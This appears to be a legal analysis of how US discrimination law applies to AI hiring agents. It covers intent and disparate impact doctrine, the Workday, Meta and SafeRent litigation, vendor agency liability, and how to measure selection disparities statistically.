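The federal government also alleged intentional discrimination in a 2022 suit over how Meta designed and used its ad delivery algorithms, which *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes. The algorithms disproportionately delivered housing ads for mostly Black zip codes to Black Facebook users and ads for mostly white zip codes to white users. Meta quickly agreed to add a second system that rebalanced who saw the ads, so the court did not rule on whether such design choices amount to intent.

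### An AI agent that relies on the trait unprompted

Now suppose that nobody wrote a rule or chose a proxy, but the lawyer obtains the AI agent's records and finds the note "may retire soon" next to the rejection of a 58-year-old applicant. Or she submits pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is typical of one racial group or another, and the AI agent favors one group's names. The iTutorGroup applicant ran the same kind of test by changing the birth date on her own application.

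The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII's words "because of" as requiring but-for causation, meaning the result would have been different without the trait. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court explained the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A name-swap test does this almost literally. Title VII also has a lower standard for race, color, religion, sex and national origin, under which the trait need only be a "motivating factor" alongside others. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act requires but-for causation.

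An AI agent as erratic as Luna might give different answers to the same application, so one pair proves little. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that a language model's individual answers may vary while its pattern over many answers stays stable and testable. The lawyer therefore needs many pairs and many runs. The note in the records is weaker evidence than the test because it shows that the AI agent produced words about retirement, but not whether the applicant would have got the job without them.

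Decisions based on learned proxies are harder to classify as made "because of" race. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model never sees race but learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain neighborhoods, default more often. These facts predict default partly because they correlate with race. Banks and colleagues doubt that courts would call this a racial classification, citing *Hernandez v. New York* (1991). In that case, a prosecutor removed Spanish-speaking jurors, saying he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Supreme Court accepted this reason as race-neutral even though it might exclude many Latinos.

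A first name is technically also a proxy for race, but an employer can learn almost nothing from it about the ability to do the job. A court would therefore probably treat a consistent reaction to Black-sounding names as a reaction to race.

### A disparity the deployer knew about

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools. He alleges that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for intentional discrimination by race and age, and for disparate impact by race, age and disability.

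The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court noted that the intentional discrimination claim lacked facts about his qualifications and about whether he had disclosed his protected traits to Workday. Mobley supplied both in an amended complaint. In July the court accepted that he was plausibly qualified and that the tools could have inferred his race and age from his degree, which he earned in 1995 at Morehouse, a historically Black college.

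Mobley's intentional discrimination claims still failed because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday intended to discriminate. He had argued that the company was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but awareness isn't enough under a Ninth Circuit rule, which that court had repeated only weeks earlier in a case against Uber. Mobley can ask to restore the claims if Workday's documents reveal discriminatory intent. His disparate impact claims went ahead on largely the same facts.

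The rule follows *Feeney*. The US Supreme Court admitted that it would be "disingenuous" to call the harm to women unintended in the sense that no one could foresee it, since everyone knew that most veterans were men. But the Court held that discriminatory purpose requires the legislature to have "selected or reaffirmed" its policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," the effect on women. *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but courts apply much the same idea to the employment statutes.

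The word "reaffirmed" matters to deployers because a decision to keep a system can be as intentional as the decision to buy it. Suppose an employer's head of personnel receives a report that the AI agent hires women at a much lower rate than men. If she replies that the new staff are excellent and the system should stay, she is keeping it in spite of the effect. If she replies that the teams get on better with fewer women, she is keeping it because of the effect. Plaintiffs use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, to look for messages like the second.

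In 2015, Amazon discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built, but not used, was marking down female applicants. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues that if Amazon had used the tool and an employee had noticed the pattern, that knowledge would not have turned accidental bias into intentional discrimination. It would have weakened the company's defense to an effects claim, because adjusting the algorithm was an obvious alternative.

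Adjusting an AI agent to reduce a racial disparity could also create legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Combined with *Feeney*, this view gives employers a reason not to act, because an employer who knows of a disparity and leaves it alone has no discriminatory purpose, but one who tries to reduce it may.

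### Can software discriminate on purpose?

The answer to the question about unprompted reliance depends on how the law should treat a decision-maker with no mind, or with none that a court can examine.

Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when applied to developing or deploying an AI system. Complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would let a judge infer what some person wanted. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* adds the problem of deciding whose intent is relevant. It might be that of the people whose past decisions became training data, the developers who selected the data and tested the system, or the users, and the combination can change each time the system runs.

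This is persuasive for patterns that a model learned by itself, but too broad otherwise. The allegations against iTutorGroup raised no difficulty about intent, and neither would a vendor's secret filter against certain colleges, once discovered. People can still discriminate on purpose when they use automation, and the prompt may preserve better evidence of it than a conversation between managers would.

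Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should not look for a state of mind in an AI program, but should treat the program as having intended whatever results were reasonably foreseeable. They reason that subjective standards protect human liberty, which software does not have. For example, liability for speech can depend on what the speaker knew, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake may stay silent. Where a rule requires knowledge or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

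The proposal is worked out for defamation and copyright, and it doesn't transfer easily to discrimination. A presumption that foreseeable consequences are intended is familiar from personal injury law, but the Supreme Court refused to adopt it in *Feeney*, where Massachusetts would have lost under it. The reasonable care standard transfers better. It would make an employer liable for deploying an untested AI agent that a careful employer would have tested. This negligence rule resembles Colorado's abandoned 2024 statute more than either theory in Title VII. It would also be easier on careful employers than disparate impact law, under which care is no defense if the practice lacks a justification.

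Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the concept of intent but change how courts assign it. They cite experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. That conduct would count against identifiable people or companies, such as the developer or the deployer, without making the AI agent a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that under this scheme, attribution "can operate without status." The factors could cover an AI agent that persistently steered jobs toward younger applicants.

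The most direct position is that software commits disparate treatment whenever it relies on a protected trait, even if nobody intends it. A manager who rejects applicants because of race makes the employer liable even if the directors know nothing and their policy forbids it. An employer who replaces the manager with an AI agent that does the same thing should not escape that liability. Ayres and Balkin state the general principle that nobody should "obtain a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one.

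Older cases give this position some support. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions. The employer had accurately predicted that women as a group would live longer, and it bore them no ill will, but it treated each woman differently because of her sex. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court in Boston said that disparate treatment includes decisions based on stereotypes the decision-maker isn't conscious of, which means that awareness isn't essential under the court's reasoning.

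The main objection is that a human made the choice in each of those cases. The pension plan's managers knew they were using sex, and the Kodak supervisor had some state of mind, even if we don't know what it was. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that disparate treatment must be intentional. When a manager acts from prejudice, the law attributes the manager's motive to the employer, but an AI agent may have no motive to attribute. It also seems harsh to call a deployer an intentional discriminator because of a pattern it didn't know about. This second concern is less serious than it seems, because punitive damages under Title VII already require malice or reckless indifference.

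The statutory phrase "because of" describes a cause, so the text favors the reliance argument when a swap test shows that the trait changed the result. But courts have insisted on intent, which favors the deployer. *Mobley* does not settle the question. The US District Court for the Northern District of California warned in that case that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "potentially gut" discrimination law, but it was discussing whether a vendor can be liable at all. On intent, the court looked only for evidence of what Workday meant to do, and the plaintiff had no swap test. For now, a lawyer with a good swap test should plead both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

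### Whose intent does a disparity reveal?

Under the June 9 reading, unequal effects count only as evidence of likely intent, so the whole case would be about intent. The Office of Legal Counsel infers intent by ruling out innocent explanations. If an employer has no plausible job-related reason for its practice, or refuses an alternative that works equally well, costs no more and has a smaller racial effect, the office infers that the employer probably kept the practice at least partly because of its effects, which is the intent *Feeney* requires. The office describes this inference as objective, so a plaintiff need not prove what anyone actually thought.

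The office finds support in *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court compared some job tests to the fable of the stork and the fox. In the fable, a host serves milk in a dish the guest can't drink from. The office stresses that the host knew the guest couldn't drink and wanted that result. The Court, however, used the fable to say that Congress requires a vessel everyone can use.

Treating effects as evidence of intent makes sense when managers make the decisions, because a lopsided promotion record can reveal a prejudice that a manager would deny. It is less clear what a lopsided record reveals in the hiring example. The vendor's engineers may never have heard of the employer, and the head of personnel saw none of the 4,000 applications. If the model learned from old hiring records, the disparity might accurately reveal the prejudice of managers who retired before the applicant applied.

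The office's best answer is that a person still decides whether to keep the system. Suppose the applicant's expert shows that the same AI agent, with one input removed, finds equally good workers at no extra cost and halves the racial gap. If the employer refuses to remove that input, a person has made a suspicious choice, even though no person chose among the applicants. If nobody wanted the disparity at any stage, the office would say that the employer has not violated Title VII, because the law requires equal treatment, not equal results.

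But an employer that never tests its AI agent has nothing to refuse, and the obvious innocent explanation for its failure to act is that it trusted the vendor and didn't look. Such inattention is likely to be common, so the inference of intent will be weakest where the employer has automated the most. If liability required proof of intent, an employer could replace its hiring managers with an AI agent and, with much less legal risk, keep a disparity that might have exposed someone's motive, but the result in *Griggs* rules that out.

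The 1991 Act also poses a problem for the office's position. When Congress added compensatory and punitive damages for "intentional discrimination," it expressly excluded practices unlawful because of their disparate impact. That exclusion would be strange if every disparate impact violation were a case of probable intent, though the office could reply that a strong inference of intent is still less than proof.

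Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms help plaintiffs even if the doctrine exists only to expose hidden intent, because algorithms are easier to test than people. They call human thought "the original black box." They are right when someone has written a secret filter into the algorithm, because repeated testing could reveal the filter, which would lead back to its author. But when the model learned a pattern by itself, the tests may measure the disparity perfectly without showing any person's purpose.

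The Office of Legal Counsel calls Title VII's main prohibition "motive-based," and in the same paragraph it reads "because of" as but-for causation. These two descriptions rarely conflict when a human manager decides, but they can when an AI agent does. Suppose a swap test, which changes only the name on an application, shows that a rejected applicant would have been hired under a white-sounding name. Race caused the rejection, though no one had a racial motive. On the causal reading, she has a disparate treatment claim without any statistics about the other 3,999 applicants. On the motive reading, she has no disparate treatment claim, and she has no disparate impact claim either unless the employer did something else suspicious.

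## Deciding who answers for the AI agent's choices

The rejected applicant in the hiring example needs a defendant whether she alleges intentional discrimination, disparate impact or both. The AI agent can't be one, because discrimination statutes bind people and organizations, and the common law of agency treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The possible defendants are the employer that gave the AI agent its goal, the vendor that supplied it, and perhaps the companies whose models the vendor built on.

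### The deployer keeps the duty

In principle, the employer is the easiest of these to sue, because Title VII covers any practice an employer "uses," even if somebody else designed it. Duke Power had not written the Wonderlic test, but that did not protect it from liability.

The Supreme Court addressed an employer's responsibility for an outside company's practice more directly in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees buy a pension from any of several companies the state had picked, all of which paid women smaller monthly annuities than men. The Court held the state responsible because it had chosen the companies. *Norris* was a disparate treatment case, but the Court's reasoning about responsibility does not depend on that theory.

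In 2023 the EEOC told employers that they could be liable under Title VII for the disparate impact of an algorithm supplied by a vendor, and that the vendor's mistaken assurance about its tool would not necessarily protect them. The agency took that guidance off its website in January 2025, but the statute it described hasn't changed. Because disparate impact doesn't depend on fault, an employer that asked its vendor careful questions and got wrong answers is as exposed to liability as one that never asked.

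### The lawsuit against Meta

Meta built the systems at issue in *Does 1 through 26 v. Meta Platforms*, so there is no vendor to blame. The company selected about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, for layoffs in May 2026. Twenty-six anonymous current and former employees sued on July 13. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) describes the case as one of the first about using AI to fire people.

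The employees claim that Meta chose people with the help of activity monitoring, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. In *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*, Ortutay and Olson (2026) quote the central allegation that employees on protected leave "by design" cannot accumulate many of these scores. Quartz (2026) reports that the complaint also names "second brain" AI agents trained on individual employees' files and messages. The complaint alleges that the list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work."

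The disparate impact claim is based on sex. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men, so a system that records absence as low output disadvantages women more. The employees also rely on the Family and Medical Leave Act, which forbids employers to count protected leave as a negative factor, as Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains. That claim is simpler because it doesn't require comparing groups.

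Meta denies that AI made the choices. One of its personnel directors declared that they were "made by human business leaders based on documented, neutral criteria." If that is true, the employees lose their most striking allegation, but the denial doesn't answer a claim about effects. Duke Power's diploma rule was documented and neutral too. If the leaders relied on productivity scores that drop during leave, those scores could be the unlawful practice, no matter who approved the list. Meta also denies that it treated AI usage as a reason to select anyone, which is a stronger answer.

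On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits," but the employees could not rebut Meta's account because "they were not in the rooms where it happened." He thought money could repair most of the harm. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he was more concerned about four employees on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have to leave the country, and he ordered the company to explain why it had selected them. At an August 24 hearing, he said the record still did not persuade him that the employees were likely to win. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that he considered arbitration the more likely place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

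The employees had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta in private arbitration, and the lawsuit only asked the court to preserve their jobs in the meantime. Wiessner notes in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit* that most American workers have signed similar agreements, which rule out class actions. Arbitration is also confidential, so if one employee's lawyer obtains records showing that the scores penalize leave, the next employee's lawyer has to start again. The main obstacle to suing a deployer is therefore usually finding out what it did, rather than establishing its legal duty.

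### Why Mobley sued the vendor

The leading case is against a vendor, Workday, partly because Workday has no arbitration agreements with the people who apply for its customers' jobs. Derek Mobley's complaint named no employer. His rejections came from many employers in different industries that all used Workday, and a suit against any one of them would have covered only part of the pattern.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes how Mobley applied for jobs. He usually found an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn and followed a link to a Workday page on the employer's website, where he created an account and submitted his resume. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, on which he says people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse.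 Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose qualifications allegedly matched those of the job he was already doing there as a contractor. The rejection came at 1:50 a.m., one of several he received in the middle of the night.

Mobley first sued Workday as an "employment agency," a category that Title VII regulates separately from employers. The court dismissed that complaint in January 2024. According to Proskauer (2024), a law firm, the judge could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" was supposed to be discriminatory. Mobley's second complaint added two theories: that Workday was the employers' legal agent, and that it was an "indirect employer" with power over his access to their jobs.

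The employment agency theory failed again in July, this time for good. The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer," and the court read "procure" to mean finding people. Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. The EEOC, which still supported such suits at the time, had argued in a brief that screening and referring candidates was classic agency work, but the court disagreed.

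That part of the ruling may not cover newer products. Workable's AI agent searches for candidates and contacts them before it screens anyone, which is much closer to procuring. But showing that a vendor is an employment agency might not help an applicant with a disparate impact claim, because Workday also argued that the statutes don't allow such claims against employment agencies, and the court didn't have to decide that question.

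The surviving theory rests on the definition of "employer", which in Title VII, the age act and the disabilities act includes "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that these words only make employers responsible for what their agents do, and don't make the agents liable. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold individual supervisors liable. The judge ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, and rejected it anyway because *Miller* protected individual employees with limited means, whom their employer could easily discipline, while Workday is a large company whose customers allegedly don't have tight control over its tools.

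The court instead followed older decisions from other appeals courts, under which the test is whether the employer handed over a function that employers traditionally perform. In *Spirt* (1982), a university's pension administrator was liable under Title VII for using tables that gave women lower benefits, and the appeals court didn't consider whether a machine calculated them. Rejecting applicants is also a traditional employer function, and the court saw no reason to treat its delegation differently because software did the rejecting.

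To show where liability ends, the judge described an employer that sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because its program isn't used to decide whom to hire. Neither is an email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's software allegedly did more than apply its customers' criteria "in a rote way," by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

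A vendor may therefore escape liability if its software enforces a blatantly illegal age limit that the customer typed in, while a vendor whose software exercises judgment is exposed even if no one had bad intent. This result is odd, but it makes sense if liability follows the decision, because in the first case the customer had already made it.

### What Workday says, and what remains to be proved

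Workday says it sells software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that it performed no "administrative function traditionally exercised by the employer," according to a summary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary. Likewise, in its product sheet, Sean, the fictional recruiter, decides who moves forward.

No court has yet decided whether Mobley's allegations are true. A judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations on a motion to dismiss, so the 2024 order holds only that a vendor that did what Mobley describes would be the employers' legal agent. In May 2025 the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 can join by opting in. The court had declarations from four other applicants who said they had submitted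 hundreds of applications through Workday and been rejected nearly every time. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

In July 2025 the court extended the collective to HiredScore, a product line Workday acquired in 2024 that recommends candidates for recruiters to review. Workday can exclude a customer by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used the AI features to score or screen anyone. The parties were still exchanging evidence in late April 2026, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The answer to whether customers let the software decide will depend on that evidence and may differ by customer.

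### Controlling what you can't inspect

Title VII doesn't define "agent." The Supreme Court held in *Darden* (1992) that such an undefined term carries its common-law meaning, which lawyers usually look for in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* applies the Restatement's definition to hiring software. For the software vendor to be the employer's agent, the employer must indicate that it wants the vendor to act for it, and the vendor must agree or simply start doing the work. The vendor must also act on the employer's behalf and be subject to the employer's control.

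Only control is hard to show. In the hiring example, the employer signed a contract and handed over its job descriptions, and the AI agent fills the employer's jobs. But the employer can't see how the AI agent ranks the 4,000 applicants and doesn't monitor the ranking. Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor, like a plumber, because its customers can neither direct nor monitor its work, and that Title VII's definition of "employer" doesn't cover it.

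Chang argues that the contract's label doesn't matter because the Restatement defines agency by the actual relationship. Under the Restatement, someone can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment, and a right to control survives even if nobody exercises it. Employers who use Workday can change its settings, audit its results, overrule it or cancel the contract. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion," meaning that the employer keeps formal control while the vendor's system makes the decisions. The practical test is decisional weight. A vendor is a legal agent if its system in effect determines who advances, but not if it only supplies a database. Recommendation products fall in between, depending on how often recruiters depart from the recommendation.

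The point about labels is correct but doesn't answer the objection, which concerns the facts of the relationship and not its name. The list of powers is also weak evidence of agency, because any customer can cancel a contract or change the settings, including the customer of a spreadsheet company. The comment about professional judgment is more persuasive. People hire lawyers because they can't do the legal reasoning themselves, and a lawyer is still the client's agent. But a client can give a lawyer instructions and expect an account of what was done. An employer that tells a vendor to ignore age may get neither compliance nor an explanation if the model has learned to infer age from other details.

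A vendor's large role in a decision is a good reason to hold it liable, but it isn't one of the Restatement's elements of agency. A strict judge could agree that Workday's software decides everything and still conclude that nobody controls Workday in the required sense. In the 2024 order, the court avoided this problem by relying on older cases about delegated functions, which hardly discuss control. Vendor liability under federal law is therefore about as secure as those cases, which the Supreme Court has never squarely reviewed.

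Chang is more persuasive on the effect of *Loper Bright*, the decision that ended judicial deference to agencies. The court drew its conclusion about legal agents from the statutes' wording and earlier cases, so that ruling did not depend on deference. Some lawyers still expect it to be defeated by the argument Workday has made against the age ruling, that it relied on the EEOC's reading of the law and became invalid when deference ended.

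California has settled much of this for its own law. Since October 2025, its rules have defined an agent as anyone who does an employer's traditional work for it, even indirectly, and they expressly include decisions made through an automated system. The definition does not mention control. California's regulators finished their rules after the federal judge's order, and Mobley's lawyers already had that order when they wrote their latest complaint. The three were therefore not very independent, though Chang describes them that way and treats their agreement as strong evidence that the theory is sound.

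State law can make it much easier to hold an AI vendor liable, as a ruling of June 22, 2026 shows. In 2024 Mobley had accused Workday of aiding and abetting its customers' discrimination under California law. He failed because he identified no customer that had discriminated and no reason to think Workday knew. The plaintiffs have since claimed that Workday itself broke the law as the employers' agent, and the court declined to dismiss that claim. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge relied on *Raines*, a 2023 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that such agents are directly liable for their own conduct. Workday's liability therefore doesn't depend on a customer's. The judge also accepted that California law can apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters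 there, so applicants in other states may be able to use it.

### Further up the chain

Suppose the vendor in the hiring example built its AI agent on a general language model rented from a large AI company. The vendor wrote the instructions and sells the result as a hiring product. But the rented model, unlike a spreadsheet, reads and judges the applications, so a test based only on where the judging happens might make the AI company liable.

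The elements of agency give a more sensible result. The AI company agreed to answer whatever the vendor's software sends, but it did not agree to choose anyone's staff. It may not know that the requests concern hiring, and the employer may never have heard of it. If its terms forbid hiring decisions without human review, it has an even stronger argument that it is not the employer's agent.

Chang discusses the companies that build the models using *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and recognized within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. Chang argues that the journalist remained the decision-maker because he chose the prompt and judged the output. That reasoning doesn't fit the hiring example, where nobody judges the output. The AI company's better defense there is that nobody delegated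 hiring to it. It would lose that defense if it sold a hiring AI agent under its own name, because it would then be the vendor.

The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is even further removed from the employer. It has no contract with the employer and can't change or withdraw a copy the employer already has. Chang concludes that only the deploying employer is liable. An employer that builds its own hiring AI agent from such a model also takes on the vendor's role. It therefore has no vendor as a co-defendant who might have shared the cost, and the applicant has one less source of evidence.

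State law on aiding and abetting could make an AI supplier liable for an employer's discrimination. In California, the supplier must know of the employer's violation and substantially help with it. Merely supplying the model would not meet that test, but an AI company might meet it if it learned that a particular customer's system was unlawfully rejecting older applicants and then helped to expand that system.

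### Landlords and credit files

Tenants can sue a vendor without proving that it is anyone's legal agent, since the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home unavailable because of race doesn't list who can violate it.

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment. The management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She sent references showing that she had paid rent on time for 16 years, but the management company said it could not override the screening result. She and another applicant sued both companies in *Louis v. SafeRent*. They alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 the federal trial court refused to dismiss the housing claim against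 SafeRent. The company later settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to limits on how it scores applicants with vouchers.

The case settled before any higher court reviewed the ruling, which doesn't bind other judges. The facts were also unusually good for an applicant, because the landlord's employees said they could not change the result, whereas most deployers will claim that their employees can. Credit law is closer to Title VII, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act regulates "any creditor," and a lender whose AI agent refuses a loan is still the creditor.

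Lawyers for job applicants have also sued under laws other than discrimination law. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, a team that includes Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, sued Eightfold, whose AI profiles and ranks candidates. They allege that the company collected data on candidates without their consent. Their main claims rest on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute, which regulate companies that compile reports on people for employers to use.

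According to Chang, the plaintiffs chose credit-reporting claims because Eightfold recommends candidates and leaves rejections to recruiters, which makes it a less promising legal agent than Workday. Plaintiffs also don't have to prove a disparity, a protected trait or intent under the credit-reporting statutes, and the federal retreat from disparate impact doesn't affect these claims. The federal statute entitles people to see their file and dispute errors, and an employer that plans to reject someone because of a report must first give them a copy. The applicant in the hiring example would learn what the vendor recorded about her, but not how it treated the other 3,999. The statute also doesn't forbid vendors from scoring people on accurate information that happens to disadvantage a protected group.

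### Who pays in the end

Vendors and deployers can agree to an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. The applicant isn't a party to the contract, so she can still sue either company. Chang expects these clauses to sort out the burden on the industry, and notes that Workday has more than ten thousand corporate customers. But a large vendor can use its standard terms to shift the risk back to a small employer that understands the AI agent least.

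Without a contract clause requiring reimbursement, an employer that pays a Title VII claim may have no way to make the vendor contribute, because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines* (1981) that Title VII gives employers no such right. Even with a clause, the employer may not recover its costs. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), an apartment company settled a claim that its buildings were inaccessible to disabled people, then tried to recover the cost from its architect. A federal appeals court refused, reasoning that federal law did not let the owner pass on the whole cost of breaching its own duty. That case concerned the housing and disabilities acts, but a vendor asked to reimburse a Title VII judgment will probably cite it.

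Contracts also affect who makes the decisions. The commentary on JD Supra suggests that vendors can reduce their risk by ensuring that customers always control how they use the tool. A vendor that follows this advice will require in its terms that the customer review every recommendation, whether or not anyone expects this to happen. The employer in the hiring example, which reviews nothing, would then breach its contract as well as risk liability under Title VII.

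## Measuring the disparity

If the applicant in the hiring example survives the motions to dismiss, she can demand the results for all 4,000 applicants, and her expert must use them to prove a disparate impact. Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity and no method for calculating it, so both sides will argue about the method as well as the numbers.

### The figures in the hiring example

The two groups, A and B, could be white and Black applicants, or men and women. The AI agent first screens all 4,000 applications, then holds chat interviews with the applicants who pass.

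| Step | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1,500 of 3,000 pass (50%) | 400 of 1,000 pass (40%) | 0.80 | 5.5 |
| Interview | 600 of 1,500 get offers (40%) | 140 of 400 get offers (35%) | 0.875 | 1.8 |
| Whole process | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 0.70 | 4.2 |

The impact ratio for the whole process is group B's selection rate divided by group A's, or 14% over 20%.

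The shortfall is the number of additional offers group B would have received at the overall offer rate. The AI agent made 740 offers among 4,000 applicants, a rate of 18.5%. At that rate, group B's 1,000 applicants would have received 185 offers. They received 140, a shortfall of 45.

Some shortfall could arise by luck. If the employer had drawn the 740 names at random, group B would have received 185 offers on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary from draw to draw, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.185 × 0.815 × 0.75, or about 10.6 offers, where 0.75 is group A's share of the applicants. The z-score is the shortfall divided by the standard deviation, or 4.2. A random draw would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 40,000 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the court can't learn the real explanation from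 this test.

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The screen has a ratio of exactly 0.80 and the interview has 0.875, so each stage meets the rule, but the whole process doesn't. The reason is that the ratios of successive stages multiply: 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. A process with five stages, each at a comfortable 0.90, would end up at 0.59. An AI agent that works in many small steps can therefore look acceptable at every step and still produce a large disparity. (Whether a plaintiff must attack one stage or may attack the whole is a separate legal question.)

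By z-score, the disparity at the screen is the hardest to attribute to chance, even though the screen just meets the four-fifths rule. The interview's z-score of 1.8 falls short of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Ratio or significance test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers.

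The rule may not survive as federal policy. The Office of Legal Counsel singled out the Guidelines for criticism in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII. The government's personnel rules stopped referring to them on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that a final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

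Rescinding the four-fifths rule would matter less in court than it might seem, because courts never had to follow it. In two 1977 cases, the Supreme Court suggested a different test, saying that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance a suspect explanation. Many lower courts rely mainly on such tests.

The impact ratio and the z-score can each mislead when used alone. Suppose an employer has 200 applicants and the same selection rates as in the hiring example, with 30 offers to 150 people in group A and 7 offers to 50 people in group B. The impact ratio is still 0.70, but the z-score is only 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap. Now suppose a vendor has a million applications, a quarter of them from group B, and the selection rates are 20% for group A and 19.5% for group B. The ratio is 0.975, which few people would call a serious disparity, but the z-score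 is 5.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The second problem will become more common as AI agents handle more applications. At the 1.1 billion applications Workday disclosed, nearly any difference would be statistically significant, so the argument would be about whether the difference is large enough to matter.

The federal appeals court in Boston faced that argument in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a challenge to a drug test that used police officers' hair. More than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. The court held that statistical significance was enough and that the officers didn't also have to show that the gap was practically important. The holding looks less extreme when one counts failures instead of passes, because Black officers failed several times as often and could lose their jobs for it. The four-fifths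 rule compares success rates, so it barely registers a gap when almost everyone passes.

In the hiring example, the employer's expert might point out that the impact ratio is uncertain. If we treat the 4,000 people as a sample of those the AI agent might have judged, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.83, which includes 0.80. The applicant's expert would reply that the whole interval is well below 1.0, the value for equal rates. Both are correct, but a judge would probably find the 45 missing offers easier to weigh than either point.

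### Who belongs in the comparison

All these figures depend on the 1,000 and the 3,000. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), one of the two cases behind the standard-deviation test, a school district outside St. Louis had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405 over two years. If the labor market included the city of St. Louis, about 15.4% of its teachers were Black, and the expected number of hires was about 62. If it excluded the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number was 23. The first gap is strong evidence of discrimination, while the second could be due to chance. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which labor market was the right one.

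An employer will want to remove from the applicant pool people who could never have been hired. Suppose the jobs legally require a license, and 300 of group B's applicants lack one but everyone in group A has it. Among licensed applicants, group B's selection rate is 140 out of 700, or 20%, and the disparity disappears. But if the license is only the employer's preference, removing those 300 people hides the effect of the requirement that excluded them. An expert shouldn't narrow the pool with a criterion that is itself under challenge.

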